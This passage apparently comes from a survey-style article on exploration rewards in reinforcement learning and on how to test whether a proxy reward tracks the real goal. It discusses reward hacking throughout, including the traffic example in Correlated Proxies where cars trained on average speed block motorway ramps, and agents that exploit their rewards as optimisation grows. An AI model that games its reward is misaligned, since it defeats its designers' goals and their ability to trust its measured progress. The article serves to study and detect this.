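Rewarding the program for the corrected surprises made almost no difference to how many it found in longer runs of 500 hypotheses. The reward came only after a test and mainly affected which area the program explored next. Within that area, the program still picked the next hypothesis at random from a list, so it kept testing ideas that earlier results had largely settled.

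Agarwal and colleagues then changed how the program picks a hypothesis. It now discards any candidate if earlier findings shift the model's belief about it by more than 0.2, then chooses the remaining candidate least similar to the hypotheses it has already tested. It also removes near-duplicates during the search, whereas the original system removed them only at the end.

Together, these changes raised the number of corrected surprises by an average of 30.62% over five datasets, or about 41 per run. The gain was about 21 per run over an ordinary search that also removed duplicates as it went, so roughly half of the improvement came from not testing the same idea twice. With the new search in place, the original reward worked about as well as the corrected one, so the choice of candidates mattered much more than the choice of reward.

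The corrected measure is still a proxy, and it can drop just because the model has become less sure. Suppose the model's initial belief in a hypothesis is 0.9 and the test lowers it to 0.25, a clear surprise. If a mixture of earlier findings first lowers the belief to 0.5, the test shifts it by only 0.25, which no longer counts as a surprise even though the model did not predict the result. GPT-4o's response to the mixed facts about health and lifespan suggests that this can happen, but it probably isn't the main effect, since the beliefs moved closer to the test results overall.

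The new search also has an advantage on this measure, because the same language model, GPT-5-mini, both filters the candidates and counts the surprises. If it fails to detect that an earlier finding implies a new hypothesis, the hypothesis passes the filter and can count as a surprise. Some of the extra surprises could therefore come from connections that the model missed.

The filter can also remove the most valuable tests. Suppose earlier findings raise the belief in a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.85, but a test would lower it to 0.2. That result would contradict the earlier findings, yet the filter discards the hypothesis because the belief has already moved by 0.35. On average, hypotheses with large shifts produce fewer corrected surprises, so the filter is a reasonable way to raise their number. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may suppress ideas worth revisiting when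 the evidence conflicts.

A higher count also doesn't show that the findings are true, important or new to people. The experts in the follow-up judged hypotheses from the original search, so it is unknown whether the 41 extra surprises would also have surprised them.

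## How can one test whether the reward tracks the goal?

The tests need problems with known answers, such as simulations or finished recordings. The agent works on them without seeing the answers, and the designer uses the answers to judge the result. Each test can mislead, so a reward that passes only one may still be a poor choice.

### Final results

The designer should first write down the goal measure, including which inputs count, how much each one matters and when the campaign ends. Choosing the measure after seeing the results makes it easy to pick one that favours the new reward. If two methods do not really differ and are compared on five independent measures, there is a 23% chance that at least one measure shows a difference at the 5% significance level.

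The policy must not have access to the goal measure. Kalinin checked for leaks by changing the hidden responses and confirming that the controller's inputs, the ranking of locations and the reward for taking an image stayed the same.

The next step is to compare the agent's final results with those of random sampling and a simple rule, such as always measuring where the model is least certain. All the methods should have the same budget, including anything needed to compute the reward, such as reference images. Giving them the same starting data makes the comparison more precise. If two methods' final errors vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8 across starting sets, sharing those sets gives the same precision with a fifth of the runs that separate sets would need.

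Final results show whether the whole system is worth using, but not why. It helps to record how much reward every policy earned, including random sampling. If a trained policy earned more reward than another policy but ended with a larger error, this suggests that the reward is misaligned, not that training failed. In a simulator, the designer can also train a policy directly on the hidden goal. If that policy does badly too, a better proxy probably wouldn't help.

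### Correlation over single steps

The designer can also record the reward and the change in the goal after every observation, then calculate the correlation between them. This takes little extra work because it uses existing runs, but the result is hard to interpret.

Suppose the reward for each action equals the true expected fall in error, so no proxy could be better. These expected falls have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each actual fall also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the reward and the actual fall is then only

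$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2}}\approx 0.20 .$$

Following this reward could still help a lot. If the agent chooses among eight actions whose expected falls are normally distributed, the best action's expected fall is on average 0.14 larger than that of a random choice. Over 100 steps, this advantage adds up to about 14 if the opportunities don't run out, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 5.

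A correlation of 0.20 is also hard to detect, because it takes about 200 independent steps to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero at the 5% level. A clearly negative correlation is more informative. Independent noise pulls a correlation towards zero but does not reverse it, so it can't easily explain the average of −0.53 for the dropout network in the microscope study.

High correlations can mislead as well. Suppose the reward at step $t$ is $1/t$ whatever the agent does, and the reductions in error shrink at the same rate. The correlation over the campaign would be close to 1, but the reward would not help the agent choose between actions. Comparing steps from the same stage of different campaigns reduces this problem.

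### Several actions from the same state

A more direct test is to save the state of a campaign, including the data, the model and the remaining budget, and try several actions from it. For each action, the program restores this state, takes the action, updates the model, and records the reward and the change in progress toward the goal. The designer can then rank the actions by each measure and compare the rankings. Kalinin's audit did not include such a ranking. The best-of-eight check of ΔBelief-RL did compare questions from the same point in a game, but its only measure of the reward was how many games the models won.

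Each action needs several repeats, each with new readings and new random choices in the model's training. In the example above, averaging 25 repeats reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the correlation for the ideal reward from 0.20 to 0.71. With 30 saved states and eight actions per state, this requires 6,000 model updates, which is easy for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

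The designer should also measure how much the agent loses by taking the action with the highest reward instead of the best one, because a high rank correlation does not rule out a large loss. Suppose there are twenty actions, and the reward ranks the worst one first and the other nineteen in the correct order. The rank correlation is still 0.71, yet an agent that maximises the reward always takes the worst action.

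This test can miss delayed benefits, such as those of taking an image in the microscope study. The designer can include them by letting one fixed policy continue from each action to the end of the campaign and comparing the final errors. The results depend partly on that policy, and the extra steps add noise. The saved states should also come from more than one policy, since a trained agent may reach states that random sampling almost never reaches.

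### Calibration

The designer should check the model's uncertainty against its actual errors on inputs that the agent did not choose. With 300 inputs, the share of true values inside a correct 95% interval has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the check can detect serious overconfidence. The designer should also check whether uncertainty and error fall by the same amount over time. If the model's average variance falls from 4 to 1 while its mean squared error falls from 4 to 3, an agent rewarded for the drop in variance has received three times as much reward as it should have.

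A calibration test can mislead, because a badly calibrated model may still rank the actions correctly, and a well-calibrated one may be learning about irrelevant inputs.

The check needs repeating for each policy, because the policy determines what data the model learns from. With Kalinin's deep kernel model, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.53 after searches for a strong response, but only 0.19 after searches for uncertainty, perhaps because the agents seeking uncertainty had already measured many of the places where the model was least certain. For the other two models, the correlation was almost the same after both kinds of search.

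### A planted source of noise

To test for attraction to noise, the designer can add an easily reached option that produces random readings unrelated to the goal, then compare the final error with and without this option and record how often the agent uses it. The reward for each use should fade towards zero, as Caron and colleagues recommend for exploration rewards in general, and the agent should come to use the option rarely.

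An agent may pass a noise test because the noise is unusually easy to recognise, as in Bhaskara and Wang's grid, where every random pattern gave almost the same error. Noise that varies in size between visits is a harder test. Adding a learnable source that looks just as complicated, such as a display that repeats a long fixed sequence, also helps, because an agent that ignores both may be avoiding anything complicated. A fading reward doesn't show that the model has learned correctly, because the reward can also fade when the model has become confident in a wrong answer.

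### Optimising harder

A reward may work well while the agent is poor at maximising it but fail once the agent improves. In the earlier example, the reward ranks the worst of twenty actions first. Suppose the actions have values of 1 to 20, from worst to best. An agent looks at a random selection of the actions and takes the one with the highest reward.

| Number of actions the agent compares | Average value of its choice |
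|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 1.0 |

A designer who tested only up to four actions would conclude that more optimisation helps. The test should therefore use more optimisation than is planned for deployment, for example by training for longer or choosing among more policies. At each stage, the designer measures both the reward and performance on the goal. If the reward keeps rising while performance falls, the agent is probably exploiting the reward. If both fall, unstable training is a more likely cause.

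### Proxies that correlate until an agent optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this kind of failure to define reward hacking. They start with a base policy representing the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

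In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the true goal is to reduce total commuting time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy in ordinary traffic. But cars trained to maximise it block the motorway ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

In all five of their environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it made the true reward fall sharply. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. The third column of figures comes from training with a penalty for states and actions that are rare under the base policy.

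| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty gave better results than the base policy in every environment. But Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and report results for the one that scored best on the true reward, which a designer may not be able to measure. In the language-model test, the "true" reward was itself a larger model of human preferences.

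They also prove a lower bound on the improvement. Let $\tilde g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $g$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$g\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\tilde g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how different the visited states and actions are from those of the base policy. With $r=0.9$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2=2$, the true gain is at least 0.43. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2 but $\chi^2$ to 25, the bound is −0.20, so the policy may be worse than the base policy despite the strong correlation.

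The main benefit of this definition for exploration rewards is that it sets a practical threshold. With random sampling as the base policy, reward hacking means that optimising the reward leads to a worse model than random sampling would. By contrast, very few proxies would avoid misalignment as defined earlier, because it requires only one pair of policies that the reward ranks in the wrong order.

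The bound is harder to use. It assumes that each reward depends only on the current state and action, but an exploration reward also depends on what the model has already learned. To satisfy the assumption, the state would have to include all the data collected so far. Two policies would rarely visit the same states, and $\chi^2$ could be very large. The correlation should also use the expected improvement after each action, because actual improvements are noisy. With actual improvements, even the ideal reward in the earlier example would have a correlation of only 0.20.

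### Distances between rewards

One can also measure the distance between the proxy and the true reward without training a policy on either. *STARC* (2023) does this with pseudometrics, which, like ordinary distances, are never negative, are the same in both directions, and cannot be shortened by going through a third point. But a pseudometric can be zero between two different rewards, which is useful when both favour the same policies.

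EPIC, an earlier measure by Gleave and colleagues, depends on a distribution over states and another over actions. The designer has to choose both distributions, which must cover every state and action. This choice affects the result because a difference between the rewards counts more in states with high probability.

In a simulator, such a distance could rule out poor candidates before compute-intensive training. It is less suitable for exploration rewards. The same observation usually earns less the second time, so the states would again have to include the model's beliefs. The distance can also be small when the reward has a serious error. If the reward is too high for one action among twenty, the average difference may be small, but a well-trained agent will still take that action.

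### Solving a small problem exactly

In a small enough problem, a program can find the best policy for the reward and the best policy for the goal, then compare them. With four actions, two possible readings and five steps, there are only 37,449 histories, including unfinished ones. The program works backwards from the last step, finding the best action after each history.

One can test a reward by computing exactly which policy earns the most of it, then checking how well that policy serves the goal. If the policy does badly, the reward is at fault, because the policy was computed without any training that could have failed. Viteri and colleagues found such policies for several well-known rewards. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the designer should check the one that serves the goal worst, because the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

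The small problem should include the traps the designer expects in the real one, such as an unlearnable display, an irrelevant location, and a choice between one long measurement and several short ones. Passing the test is still limited evidence, because the small model can usually be updated exactly, so the test can't reveal problems with a large network's approximate uncertainty.

### Comparisons based on stored data

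Some studies have applied such tests to many rewards at once. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded seven kinds of agent in three Atari games, and five of those kinds in Minecraft, for more than 2 billion steps in total. From each set of recordings they calculated the variety of images the agent saw (input entropy), the information it gained about the effects of its actions, and its empowerment. Because they used stored data, they did not have to train a new agent for every quantity.

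They compared each quantity with the task reward and with similarity to human play, measured as the overlap between the images the agent saw and those human players saw.

| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human play | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

These correlations come from only 26 pairs of agent and environment, and the results differed between games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the correlations with task reward were all between 0 and 0.19. The agent with by far the highest score there had an information gain of 0.0125, hardly more than the 0.0120 of an agent acting at random.

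The choice of agents also affects the result. In *Breakout*, the correlation between information gain and task reward is 0.91 over all seven agents. It falls to 0.60 without the agent that never acts and the one that acts at random. Including very poor agents can therefore make a quantity look better at distinguishing good agents than it is.

Matusch and colleagues counted each distinct transition only once when they estimated information gain, because the games are almost deterministic. This made their estimate similar to a measure of novelty, and its correlation with input entropy was 0.95. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest information gain, probably because moving the camera produces many different images. Matusch and colleagues did not test whether the correlations would hold if agents optimised these quantities, or whether any of the quantities is associated with a more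 accurate model.

### Comparisons that train the agents

*URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), compares eight exploration rewards by training agents on them with the same learning algorithm. An agent first controls a simulated walker, four-legged robot or robot arm for up to 2 million steps without a task. It then has 100,000 steps to learn one of four tasks for that body. The comparison also includes an agent that learns the task from scratch.

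No reward was best throughout. Two rewards for visiting varied states did best when the agents received exact positions and speeds, but a reward for prediction error did best when they received camera images. The best methods reached 40 to 70% of the score that an agent achieves after 2 million steps of training on the task itself. With exact positions and speeds, an agent that started from scratch did about as well as most of the exploration methods.

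The study also varied how long the agents trained on the exploration rewards. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer training did not improve later performance or made it worse. This could mean that the agents were exploiting their rewards, but Laskin and colleagues also suggest that better methods of adapting the trained agents to new tasks might help. The benchmark measures how quickly an agent learns a task, so its results are only indirect evidence of how accurate a learned model is.

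A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores from camera images, using agents that learn a model of their environment. Much of the earlier shortfall may therefore have come from the learning method rather than the rewards. According to the paper, however, the benchmark is easier for such agents because the environment barely changes when the task is introduced.

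*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that several earlier surveys classified exploration rewards without testing them in a common framework, and that some experimental studies left out rewards for learning skills. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares novelty, information gain and empowerment, and reports that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty, both in small environments and with an agent that learns a world model. That agent's information-gain reward is the difference between its beliefs about the current state before and after an observation. A random display could keep this difference large, so adding a noise source to the environment would be a useful further test.

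Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, found a less favourable result for information gain. They let adults and children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without telling them what to achieve. Players with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more of the game's achievements, but information gain had no consistent relationship with achievements. The researchers suggest this is because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action in every situation, even though most actions have no effect.

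The way they measured information gain may also have contributed. They averaged it over all the transitions in an episode, so repeating an action lowers the average even if the player learns something from each repeat. Matusch and colleagues used a lifetime total, which never falls. The two results therefore do not directly contradict each other.

Lidayan and colleagues also trained agents on two exploration rewards, one based on entropy and the other on information gain. The agents trained for entropy ended up with less of it than the other trained agents. Because they had not learned to obtain entropy, their performance is poor evidence about whether entropy is a good reward.
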